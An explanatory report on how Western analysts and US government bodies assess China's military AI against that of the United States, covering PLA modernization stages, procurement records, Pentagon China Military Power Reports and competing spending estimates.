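# How Western analysts judge China's military AI against that of the United States

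## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Since 2017, analysts in the United States and allied countries have tried to establish how far China's armed forces have come with artificial intelligence, what they want it for, and how they compare with the US military. In 2026 they still disagree. In March, a study from the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point, credited the United States with a "commanding" lead. Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) covered the study in April and interviewed analysts who think Beijing is backing a few areas of military AI and does not expect to catch up soon. But three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, argued in *Foreign Affairs* magazine,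 also in March, that the Chinese military's AI strategy is working. In Shimabukuro's (2026) summary, they argue that the effort has begun to produce results at scale and that American strategy does not yet account for this.

The two camps are closer than this makes them sound. Bresnick also spoke to Military Times for its "outpaced" article, saying that Chinese officials want to overtake the United States in military AI but worry about losing control of the information it uses and produces. Much of the disagreement comes from which evidence an analyst looks at, and from a few Chinese terms that do not mean quite what an English reader would guess.

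### The PLA and its three stages

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) includes China's ground forces, navy, air force, rocket force (which operates most of the country's land-based missiles) and smaller forces for space, cyber operations, information networks and logistics. It serves the Chinese Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Political commissars share authority with military commanders. The PLA has not fought a war in decades, a fact that comes up in nearly every argument about its use of AI.

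Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three stages. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) defines mechanization as the adoption of advanced machinery and equipment, informatization as the use of networks, information systems and data, and intelligentization as the use of emerging technologies such as AI. On a warship, for example, mechanization provides the engines, radar and missiles. Informatization links the ship to satellites and aircraft, so its crew can see what they detect. Intelligentization adds software that sifts the incoming data and identifies which of several hundred dots on the captain's screen is probably an American destroyer.

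The stages overlap. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reports that in a 2017 speech Xi told the PLA to finish basic mechanization by 2020 and make progress on informatization, and also to speed up intelligentization. The national five-year plan for 2021–2025 then called for all three to advance together. The order still matters in practice, because algorithms need data that only sensors and networks can supply, so a military with poor networks will get poor results from good software. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article reported on by The Decoder, an AI news site, China has already come a long way with mechanization and informatization and is now pursuing intelligentization with some urgency.

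It is hard to know when the PLA has become "intelligentized". Bresnick points out that it has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that Chinese definitions of the word are deliberately vague. Outsiders do have a large body of Chinese commentary to study, and the leadership's support for intelligentization is clear. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review of more than 100 articles and of statements by senior officers, describes it as one of Xi's top priorities.

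### The dated goals

Three dates frame the PLA's modernization. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's yearly unclassified report to Congress, usually called the China Military Power Report, sets out the public wording of each:

- By 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding, it should "accelerate the integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, and modernize its theory, organization, personnel and weapons faster.
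- By 2035 it should have basically completed its modernization.
- By 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, it should have become a "world-class" force.

Xi's 2017 speech contained the 2035 and mid-century goals. The Central Military Commission adopted the 2027 goal internally in late 2019, and the party announced it in October 2020.

These goals are of little use for judging the PLA's AI. Their public wording doesn't specify how many AI systems to field or how well they should perform. The Department of War says that China has not disclosed significant requirements of the 2027 goal, and interprets the goal to mean that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. That depends on the whole force, so the PLA could succeed with missiles and ships even if its AI disappointed, or fall short despite excellent AI. The term "world-class" is just as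 imprecise. Wang and colleagues take the PLA's most ambitious goal to be matching or exceeding US military capabilities by mid-century, but those are different ambitions, and analysts argue about them at length.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian companies, universities and technology serve military needs, while also sharing military resources and technology with the civilian sector. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 became head of the commission that runs it, according to the Department of War, which adds that Beijing has since folded it into a broader program for mobilizing the whole country's resources. China's state-owned arms conglomerates have struggled to develop the technologies that intelligentization needs, as Probasco and colleagues note, so the PLA has looked to commercial firms, many of which have never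 sold to it before. Some of the resulting uses are routine. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites analysis that the PLA has used DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of language models, to modernize military healthcare. The policy is evidence that Beijing wants civilian AI to reach the military, but analysts still have to find out whether a particular company's product has done so.

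### Why the debate begins in 2017

American unease about Chinese AI slightly predates the Chinese documents that analysts now cite for it. In February 2017, The New York Times' *China Gains on the U.S. in the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2017) reported that the United States no longer had a strategic monopoly on the technology. In July, the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan described AI as a "historic opportunity" for leapfrog development, a phrase central to the account of Chinese military ambitions in Medill's *China thinks it has found a way to surpass the U.S. military* (2020). It also set a goal of world-leading AI theory, technology and applications by 2030 (Euronews, 2026). In October, at the Communist Party's 19th Congress, Xi called for faster military intelligentization. By November, the Center for a New American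 Security, a Washington think tank, had published Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early Western study of the subject.

From 2017, analysts could quote two official Chinese texts that set dates, but writers often confuse them. The July plan is a national program for science and industry with a military component. Its 2030 target concerns Chinese AI as a whole, so China could lead the world in AI research that year and still have a military that used little of it. The October speech concerned the armed forces and set deadlines of 2020, 2035 and mid-century.

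### From a stated aim to an effect in combat

The steps from a leader's wish for military AI to a result in war are a stated aim, research, a request, purchase, fielding, practised use and effect in combat. Each step leaves different evidence. A ship-recognition algorithm, which picks out warships in satellite images, can serve as an example. The algorithm is imaginary, because no public record follows a real Chinese one through every step, but the evidence at each step is real.

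The starting point is a stated aim, such as senior officers' declaration that the PLA must find enemy forces faster than the enemy can move them. Speeches, white papers and doctrine provide plenty of evidence of such aims. The Department of War reports that the PLA's "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare, calls for AI and big data to speed up decisions as the PLA looks for weak points in the US military's operational system. Aims are easy to announce, so they are weak evidence of how far any military has progressed.

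Research comes next. A university team might, for example, train a model on labelled radar images and publish a paper showing that it can tell a destroyer from a container ship. Analysts can find such work in journals and patents. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed obstacles. He cautions that even authors inside the PLA may not know of its latest work, or may not be free to discuss it. A good score on a test set also doesn't show how well the model would handle cloud, rough seas or a ship whose crew is trying to hide.

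Then a PLA unit asks for the software by publishing a request for proposal, a public notice of what it wants to buy. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some asked for AI to find, identify and track ships, and several of these sought to combine data from different kinds of sensor. Most of the 9,000 requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting. The collection contains no classified requests and no requests for major weapons systems. A request shows what someone in the PLA wants and, if anything, suggests that the unit did not yet have it, or not in the form it needed.

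If a supplier wins the contract, an award notice may follow. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia, draws on a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The notices show that state-owned companies and defense research institutes are still the main suppliers, alongside many newer vendors that each win a small share. An outsider can learn from such a notice who will build the ship-recognition software, but not whether it arrived on time or works.

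Less public information is available about fielding, meaning delivery to ordinary units. Outsiders depend on intelligence judgments and on what Chinese state media choose to show. The Department of War lists automated detection and tracking from low-orbit satellites among the technologies that the PLA is "investing in and fielding". This is close to the algorithm in the example, but the department doesn't specify how much is investment and how much is in service. Chinese announcements are more specific but also more self-interested. Military Times reports that in March 2026 an official Chinese military website described an AI algorithm meant to cover blind spots in the air defenses of the frigate *Qinzhou*, but this is the military's own account of a single ship.

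Practised use depends more on people than on software. Operators have to know when to trust the algorithm and when it tends to be wrong, and they have to pass a ship's position to a missile unit, perhaps in another service, before the ship has moved on. Some evidence about the PLA's skill at this comes from exercises and from foreigners who have encountered it at sea and in the air. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan. It concludes that the PLA could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets it has not planned for in advance. A warship under way can easily be such a target, and even if the algorithm identifies it correctly, the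 missile may land where the ship used to be. Some of the relevant practice is also recent. According to the Department of War, a rocket force drone unit first supplied reconnaissance during an exercise aimed at Taiwan in October 2024.

The last step is effect in combat, which depends partly on what the enemy does. Enemy ships can jam sensors, tow decoys and change course, and their own side may attack the satellites overhead. The PLA has no combat record with its current equipment, so nobody, including Chinese officers, has evidence for this step. The United States has some. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Military Times that AI played a key role in American and Israeli planning in the war with Iran, identifying targets and putting together missions. His account shows that AI was used, but how much it changed the outcome is harder to say.

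### Why "who is ahead?" has no single answer

The disagreement of March 2026 looks less like a contradiction when set against these steps. The West Point study counted data centers and weighed the effect of US chip export controls. Data centers and chips are inputs to all the later steps. The *Foreign Affairs* article relied on requests and contract awards. The United States can have far more computing power while the PLA orders AI tools quickly and widely, and neither fact is enough to predict what would happen at sea.

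The two militaries may also want different things from AI. In 2020 Nand Mulchandani, then acting head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected reports of a Chinese lead but added that leadership in military AI is "application specific and context specific", The Washington Times (2020) reported. The PLA's requests for technology support his point. Probasco and colleagues found many for ways to detect submarines and other undersea targets, a pressing need for a navy that worries about American submarines, which tend to be harder to find than its own. They also found an emphasis on decision support systems, software that gathers data and suggests options to a commander, and they note that the PLA sees these as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. A Chinese general may want such a system to make up for operational experience he lacks, while an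 experienced American general may want it for speed. The US goal is broad. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to create the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force", as The Star's *The AI race* (2026) reports. If the PLA became the best in the world at spotting American ships near Taiwan, it would gain a great deal but still be far from leading in military AI as a whole.

Secrecy also makes the comparison difficult, since neither side publishes its best systems or its worst failures. Bresnick considers it hard to build a full picture of where either military stands in AI, let alone to compare them directly, and The Cipher Brief carries a warning that the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. In the PLA, secrecy can hide weakness as well as strength, even from its own commanders. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and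 proficiency reports among the possible effects of corruption. According to the Department of War, He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained in March 2024 of false reports reaching its leadership. He Weidong later disappeared from public view in a corruption inquiry.

Finally, a lead at one step may not carry over to the next. Jones and colleagues write that military equipment and technology do not turn directly into military effectiveness. For AI, the hard part may be fitting the pieces together. Wang and colleagues find that many PLA decision-makers have begun to recognize this. Connecting AI across sensors, commanders and weapons could also create new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Military Times that AI-enabled operations work best when decisions are made further down the ranks, but that the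 PLA tends to keep them at the top.

The United States has the same problem. FPRI calls bureaucratic friction the US "Achilles' heel" because it stops techniques that already work from spreading through the military. China may also have an advantage in manufacturing. Bresnick told The Star that it can make far more military equipment, and quickly. In a war, thousands of drones with a middling recognition algorithm could matter more than a few dozen with an excellent one.

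## What US government reports and commissions have said since 2017

Both camps in the argument over the PLA's AI quote the US government, whose analysts can draw on satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources that no think tank has. In 2017 the Pentagon mentioned Chinese AI in a list of research fields, next to neuroscience. By December 2025 it considered AI a main part of the PLA's core concept for fighting the United States. Throughout this period, officials have been much more willing to write that China wants to lead in AI, or is catching up, than that the PLA has pulled ahead.

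### Who writes the assessments, and from what

Congress ordered the China Military Power Report in the defense law for fiscal year 2000, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense has written one almost every year since. The law requires a classified and an unclassified version. Under its text, printed at the front of the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2017* (2017), the report must cover the "current and probable future course" of the PLA's military technology over the next 20 years. It must also cover Chinese strategy, organization and operational concepts, and contacts between the Chinese and US militaries. The law doesn't require a comparison of the PLA with US forces. The department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has changed only the year in the report's title since 2017.

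The public version of the report cost about $97,000 to prepare for the 2017 edition and about $181,000 for the 2019 edition, nearly all of it for the department's own labor. Those sums presumably exclude the cost of the satellites and intercepts behind the findings. *Sounding the Warning*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, treats the report as the official view of both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

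Each edition of the Pentagon's annual report on China's military mostly covers the previous calendar year. The December 2025 edition describes the PLA of 2024, so by the end of 2026 much of its evidence is two years old. This delay matters little for assessing shipyards, which take years to build, but it matters a great deal for language models because they change quickly.

Other official bodies write about the same subject for different reasons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes an Annual Threat Assessment covering the whole world. The Congressional Research Service briefs members of Congress. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which sat from 2018 to 2021, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) have had to recommend policy as well as describe China. Congress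 created the USCC in October 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* includes a study of the AI "tech stack", the layers of technology from chips to finished applications.

Under a standing directive, US intelligence analysts use "likely" or "probably" for a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certainly" for 95 to 99 percent. The Department of War uses the same terms in its reports on China. It wrote in December 2025 that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargames, and that Chinese commercial AI "probably will benefit" the PLA's cyber capabilities. If the department uses these terms as intelligence analysts do, it was nearly certain about the wargames but saw roughly a 20 to 45 percent chance that its judgment about cyber capabilities was wrong.

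In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" refers only to the strategy's existence, and the agencies gave no odds on its success. Many official statements about Chinese AI, including some of the most quoted, contain no probability word.

### From "informatized" to "intelligentized" war, 2017 to 2024

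In 2017 the Pentagon said the PLA was preparing for "informatized local wars", which it defined as "regional conflicts defined by real-time, data-networked command". Such wars would rely on networks and precise missiles, as the US campaign in the Persian Gulf had. AI appeared among the research priorities of China's five-year plan for 2016–2020, grouped with neuroscience. The Pentagon estimated that the Chinese arms industry was "one-to-two generations" behind its main competitors. That estimate covered weapons in general, and the Pentagon made no separate estimate for AI.

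China's national AI plan of July 2017 came out too late for that edition. The Department of Defense's 2018 edition covered the plan and gave AI its own two-sentence entry in a list of leading-edge technologies. The department wrote that Chinese priorities "include autonomous and swarm intelligence" and that China "wants to be the world leader in AI by 2030". The word "intelligentization" also appears in the 2018 edition, but it refers to Chinese industry putting AI into whole supply chains. The department was tentative about military uses, writing that AI "could contribute" to future autonomous systems such as missiles, to swarms or to cyber capabilities.

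The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (April 2018) reported that experts disagreed widely about how much AI would affect combat. A few analysts expected almost no effect, while a larger number expected AI to change combat at least gradually and perhaps radically.

The Department of Defense's report on China's military was more specific by the spring of 2019. That year's edition lists potential military uses for AI and advanced robotics, including forecasting, surveillance, command networks, human-machine teams, swarms and lethal autonomous weapons. The department thought these might arrive quickly because China was willing to put new technology into use "rapidly and at massive scale" and was pursuing military-civil fusion. For these reasons, it said, the PLA "would likely quickly benefit" from any Chinese breakthrough with a military use. It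 did not say that such a breakthrough had happened.

The 2019 report also came closer than its predecessors to ranking Chinese science. According to the report, decades of acquiring foreign technology had placed Chinese researchers "at, or near, the forefront of many scientific fields". One example was Yitu, a Chinese start-up that won a facial recognition contest sponsored by the US government in November 2017. This literature rarely cites a Chinese win on a stated test, but Yitu was a civilian company and the task had only some military uses. The Pentagon still expected the PLA to prepare for an informatized war.

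In July 2019 the Chinese government published a defense white paper stating that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and the Pentagon took up the idea in its 2020 report. According to a C4ISRNET article excerpted in Inside Quantum Technology's *China Moving Toward New 'Intelligentized' Approach to Warfare Says Pentagon*, the report describes a Chinese belief that AI, cloud computing, big data, quantum information and unmanned systems are driving a shift toward "intelligentized" warfare. Chinese leaders expected this shift to bring a revolution in military affairs, with commanders combining information and making decisions faster. These beliefs are not evidence of what the PLA could do.

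The 2020 edition also lists areas in which China was already ahead of the United States. Asia Times' *Pentagon report fires multiple warnings on China* (2020) names them as shipbuilding, land-based conventional and cruise missiles, and integrated air defenses. AI is not on the list. Editions from the early 2020s did credit China with leading the world in some civilian applications of AI, such as facial recognition, but these are very different from military applications such as a destroyer's targeting system.

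Later editions put China at the center of US planning. In the preface to the 2021 edition, the Department of Defense called the report a "baseline assessment" of the department's "pacing challenge", meaning the rival against which it measures its progress. The department first described multi-domain precision warfare in the 2022 edition, a year after the PLA began discussing the concept.

The series began covering generative AI soon after chatbots became popular. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* quotes a passage on deepfakes from the 2024 edition. The Pentagon reported complaints from Chinese military researchers that the PLA had too few people with the foreign languages and cultural knowledge to write convincing fake content. The newest generative AI offered "a potential technical solution". The PLA's interest in the technology came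 partly from a weakness, as did its interest in decision support systems, which are meant to make up for inexperienced officers.

Differences between editions of the Pentagon's China Military Power Report can reflect changes in format as well as changes in the Pentagon's views. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a new way of counting PLA units and warned that the numbers could differ from earlier ones without any "sudden change in capability". In 2019 it reorganized the chapters. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025), a notice on the website of the China scholar Andrew Erickson, points out that the latest edition concentrates on new developments and leaves out the general background of earlier years. A missing phrase may therefore have been cut to save space. The appearance of the term "intelligentized" warfare is better evidence of a change in substance, since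 Chinese official documents changed their language at about the same time.

### The December 2025 edition

The 25th edition came out on December 23, 2025. In its executive summary, the Department of War wrote that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military technology, and listed military AI as the first example, before biotechnology and hypersonic missiles. The account in the chapters that follow is more mixed.

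AI matters most in the passage on multi-domain precision warfare, the PLA's core concept. The department says the PLA would link its sensors, communications and command posts into one network under a centralized command. AI would sort through the data the network collects, and commanders would use missiles, aircraft, ships and cyber forces simultaneously against any weak point it revealed. Suppose American fighters near Taiwan depended on a few tanker aircraft flying from a single airfield. Software comparing satellite images with radio signals and flight patterns might identify the tankers as the weak point. The PLA could then attack the airfield instead of the fighters, which could not stay in the air for long without the tankers.

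The department thinks the concept probably links the PLA's top-level strategy, which is secret, to the doctrine its officers train by. PLA writers want it to help "predict" and "design" future wars and to guide what kind of force the PLA builds. If so, AI should affect what the PLA buys and how it trains. But the department hedges its description with "as envisioned" and "would". It also writes that the PLA is "still developing" its theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare, and spent 2024 experimenting.

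The department's finding that drew the most attention was that Chinese companies and universities had made progress during 2024 on large language models and on models that reason step by step. This progress, it wrote, "narrowed the performance gap" with the US models "currently leading the field". It listed three military uses: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring fake content to particular audiences. The department also wrote that the PLA keeps in touch with civilian developers through conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks, which give it an "opportunity to incorporate" private-sector breakthroughs into military systems.

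The opportunity the department describes falls short of a working system. The department cites no benchmark for the narrowed gap and does not give the gap's size before or after. The comparison is between civilian models, and the Pentagon has its own access to the American ones. In the same month, DefenseScoop reports, it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. A narrower gap between the best Chinese and American models would narrow the gap between the two militaries only if both were equally good at using the models.

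The department is most definite about AI already in use when it describes hacking. It reports that by 2024 Chinese state-affiliated hackers had used AI to help survey networks, trick people into giving up access and refine their commands, but it does not say whether these hackers belonged to the PLA. It also writes that the Chinese defense industry is "delivering" AI capabilities to the PLA, without saying which ones or how many.

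The department was unimpressed by much of what Chinese companies advertised. Drones with AI for navigation and coordination still generally needed people to program in fixed targets, fly them remotely or provide "extensive inputs". The department described the AI features displayed at China's main air show in November 2024 as either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" capabilities for narrow tasks. It added that limited access to high-performance chips still held back the Chinese AI sector. News coverage of the report included very little of this, and the executive summary included none of it.

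The preface surprised people who follow the series with its tone. It says that relations with China are "stronger than they have been in many years" and that the United States does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China. It also promises wider contacts between the two militaries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the report departs from the language of recent editions. Yet on the next page, the executive summary warns that China's buildup has made the US homeland "increasingly vulnerable". The preface sets out the policy of an administration that wanted calmer relations with Beijing. Nothing in the chapters suggests that the PLA's AI had become less of a concern, and neither this softer tone nor a harsher one in an earlier year is good evidence about Chinese capabilities.

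Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, calls the edition's main theme "simultaneous disruption and progress", with purges of senior officers and arms executives continuing as the PLA moves toward its 2027 goals. The department does not assess how the purges have affected AI programs, although removing the people who run weapons procurement could plausibly slow those programs.

The department does not appear to have published its 2026 edition as of early December. That may mean very little, because the last edition also came out late in the year.

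### The NSCAI, the intelligence agencies and Congress

The best-known official forecast came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission treated the United States as the world's leader in AI but judged that China was already a peer in many areas and ahead in some applications. It warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade, by about 2031, if current trends did not change. It separately warned that the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage within the same ten years unless they adopted AI faster.

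These two warnings are distinct, though people often quote them as one. The forecast about world leadership concerned research, companies and talent across the whole economy. The one about the armed forces depended on how quickly the US military adopted AI, so it could come true even if American companies kept building the best models. Both are conditional, which makes them hard to judge right or wrong. If China has not overtaken the United States by 2031, a defender of the commission can say that Washington changed the trend, for example by restricting China's access to advanced chips from 2022. The commission wanted to provoke this kind of response, so its date works better as a warning than as a prediction.

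The intelligence agencies have said little in public about military AI. In May 2017, Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the use of AI by adversaries in general could have profound effects, including better foreign weapons and a greater risk of cyberattack. In January 2019 he reported that the overall US lead in science and technology was shrinking. The March 2025 assessment is much more specific about China. Besides its judgment on Beijing's strategy for 2030, it says the PLA probably plans to use language models to deceive, by producing fake news and imitating real people. This matches what the Pentagon had written about deepfakes a few months earlier, but it is weak confirmation because the agencies contribute to both documents. None of these statements ranks the PLA's AI against that of the US military.

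In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published a report on the PLA's use of commercial AI models. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news item on ChinaTechNews, the committees found that the PLA has used Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, in exercises in "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, which are practice networks where trainees can attack without harming anyone. Procurement records showed that the military had sought servers that could run such models for a command system. The PLA had also explored running several Chinese models on isolated internal networks, for writing software and for AI agents, and using AI for medical records and clinical decisions.

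The committees also reported that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had made several visits to the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, most recently in August. What they discussed is unknown.

This evidence goes further than the Pentagon's "opportunity to incorporate" because it includes named models, named tasks and a military user. It is still evidence of use and demand, and a model good enough for a training exercise may not be good enough to get into a defended American network. The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, want wider restrictions on Chinese models in federal contract work and critical infrastructure. That policy can be sensible whether the PLA uses the models well or badly, so the committees had little need to assess how well it uses them.

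### Investing, closing the gap and being ahead

Official writers claim that China is investing heavily in AI, that it is closing the gap with the United States, and that it is ahead, often making these claims within a page of one another. Each claim needs its own evidence. A country can spend more every year and still fall further behind if its rival spends better, and it can cut its lag from a year to six months without ever catching up.

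There is strong evidence that China is investing heavily in AI. In 2019 the Pentagon estimated that Chinese state funds for priority industries had raised hundreds of billions of dollars, though AI was only one of those industries. In 2025 it listed continued Chinese investment in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. However, the official reports seldom show what the PLA has gained from this spending.

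There is less official evidence that the gap is closing, and most of it concerns civilian AI. The finding on language models is the clearest example. A similar finding about the PLA's fielded AI would require a measure that applies to both militaries, such as how quickly each can find and strike a moving ship, and the Pentagon has not published one.

The claim that China is ahead in military AI is the rarest in these reports. The Pentagon does say that China leads in other areas. In 2020 it named ships, missiles and air defenses. In December 2025 it credited China with "the world's leading hypersonic missile arsenal" and wrote that China "leads the world" in researching and commercializing several advanced energy technologies, but it also wrote that American language models led. This pattern is better evidence of the Pentagon's view than any single phrase, because it shows no general reluctance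 to report a Chinese lead. It doesn't prove that the US military is ahead, since the department never set out to compare the two forces' AI.

The three claims are easiest to confuse when an official text moves quickly from one to another. The passage on language models in the 2025 edition covers progress in civilian models, then their possible military uses, then the PLA's contacts with civilian laboratories. Every sentence may be accurate, but a hurried reader could conclude that the PLA's AI has nearly caught up with the Pentagon's, a claim that appears in none of them. To support that conclusion, the reader would also have to know that the PLA had put the models into service, that they worked, and that the US military had not done the same thing sooner or better.

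### Objections to the official reports

According to the Heritage Foundation, China's government protests every year that the Pentagon's report feeds the idea of a "China threat". Li Yan, who works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed think tank in Beijing, takes much the same view. In *Inside the China Military Power Report*, Li (2020) wrote that the Pentagon's report relies on "information scraped from the internet" and is full of speculation and smears.

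Li has an obvious interest in discrediting the report, but he has a point about its sources, at least on AI. Much of the identifiable evidence on AI in the 2025 edition is public: air show displays, a scientific paper by DeepSeek, and a statement by Huawei's founder. Public evidence can be good, but air show brochures are poor evidence that a drone works, as the Pentagon said. The larger problem is that many of the report's other statements come with no source, so a reader can't tell whether the finding that Chinese language models have narrowed the gap rests on secret testing or on published benchmarks.

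The 2025 edition's counts of Chinese surveillance and reconnaissance satellites don't match. It gives China more than 359 as of January 2024, then reports a few pages later that China launched 67 more during 2024, for a total of more than 500. Adding 67 to 359 gives only 426. Perhaps the two passages use different definitions, or one of them is out of date, but the department doesn't explain. The count matters because these satellites would supply much of the data for any Chinese AI that tracks ships.

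The usual defense of the report is that its writers have seen classified evidence they cannot show. This deserves some weight, because the law requires a classified version of the report, so the writers should know when secret evidence contradicts a public claim and can leave that claim out. Their access probably helps most with things that satellites and intercepts can detect, such as a new unit, a test or an order to move equipment, and less with judging how good software is. Intercepted PLA reports can also be wrong if units falsified their results, the same problem that misinforms the PLA's own leaders.

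Outsiders can sometimes question the Pentagon about its China Military Power Report. Chad Sbragia, then the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, discussed the 2020 edition with reporters the day before it came out (transcript in *Press Briefing on the 2020 China Military Power Report*). The department released the 2025 edition "quietly", in DefenseScoop's word, just before the Christmas holiday.

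Another complaint is that the report describes only one side. Asia Times observed in 2020 that because the Pentagon does not focus on the US military's own position, its claims about China go "largely unchallenged". It gave the example of the Pentagon counting 350 Chinese ships and submarines against 293 American ones without considering their quality. The problem is worse for AI, where there is no agreed thing to count. If the department reports that a Chinese drone still needs a human to program its targets, a reader will want to know how many American drones do too. The report leaves this out because Congress asked for an account of the PLA. It was not designed to show who is ahead, but journalists and politicians use it to argue about that.

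The trade press has complained of blandness rather than exaggeration. Shephard Media's *Pentagon's China report becomes more pastel* mocked the $97,000 edition of 2017 for its "pretty pastel pages" and found little new in it. Political framing can evidently make a report blander as well as more alarming, and the 2025 preface is another example. On AI, the department's statements may deserve the most trust when they work against its own interests. It called Chinese AI "modest" even though doing so does not help it get money from Congress to compete with China.

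## Estimates of military AI spending

The Pentagon's reports lack a common measure of Chinese and American military AI, and spending is hard to use as one. Outsiders don't know what the PLA spends on AI, and the American total depends on whether a drone flown by a human counts as AI. Writers have used figures for China ranging from about $300 million a year to $70 billion, partly because the figures measure different things.

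### The $70 billion figure

At a breakfast in Washington on July 26, 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, put "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China" at $12 billion in 2017. She expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That implies growth of about 80 percent a year. According to Pawlyk's *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she added, "Go compare what we're spending to what China is spending."

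The comparison was hard to make even then, because estimates of US spending differed. Pawlyk wrote that the Pentagon was spending "hundreds of millions" on AI, but also cited an estimate by the research firm Govini that the department had spent $7.4 billion on emerging technologies in fiscal year 2017, about a third of it on AI. A third would be roughly $2.4 billion.

Jamieson didn't explain who had made the estimate for China or how. In late 2019 MIT Technology Review called its origin "something of a mystery", and researchers at Georgetown's CSET noted that the method behind it was not public. Jamieson had just mentioned China's plan for a domestic AI industry worth $150 billion, and offered the estimate to put that number into perspective, so she may well have meant the whole Chinese market, including spending by private companies.

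Other writers then treated the $70 billion as government research money. In July 2019 an opinion article in The Hill compared it with the $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research in fiscal year 2020. This made China appear to outspend the United States by more than 17 to 1, but the $70 billion may have been a whole country's spending, while the $4 billion was one department's research budget. People lobbying for US programs later found the figure useful.

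### CSET's estimate of public research spending

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (December 2019), CSET researchers Acharya and Arnold tried to estimate how much the Chinese government had spent on AI research and development in 2018. China publishes no AI research budget, so they took the Ministry of Finance's totals for research of all kinds and estimated what share of each went to AI.

The ministry reported $9.4 billion for basic research. To estimate AI's share, Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research. A keyword search found 1,268 AI-related grants, worth 3.1 percent of the foundation's grant money that year. In the foundation's accounts for its main program, AI's share was 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. Acharya and Arnold put AI's share of basic research spending at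 1 to 3 percent.

Applied research and experimental development cost much more, $53.9 billion. Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share of this from funding calls for the National Key R&D Programs, which listed 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 qualified as AI under a strict definition and 85 under a looser one that included robotics and "smart" systems. The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so they assumed that each program divided its money equally among its sub-projects. This gave an AI share of 3 to 10 percent after rounding. Together with basic research, the civilian total was $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

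The defense estimate needed bolder assumptions. The ministry's accounts for science and technology included $44.8 billion that it had not assigned to any line, and earlier scholars had suspected that some of this money was military. Acharya and Arnold proceeded as follows:

1. They treated all $44.8 billion as military, to get an upper limit, although they thought this highly unlikely.
2. They assumed that about 60 percent of it paid for research and development, a share borrowed from a study of 2011 spending. This left about $27 billion.
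3. They assumed that 1 to 10 percent of the $27 billion went to AI, roughly as in civilian research.

The result was $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion. The lower figure is not a true minimum, because it also starts from the full $27 billion. If only half of the unassigned money was military, the range would fall to about $0.13 billion to $1.35 billion. The third step is a bigger problem for studying the PLA's priorities. It takes AI's share from civilian agencies, so the method can't show whether the PLA gives AI a higher priority than those agencies do.

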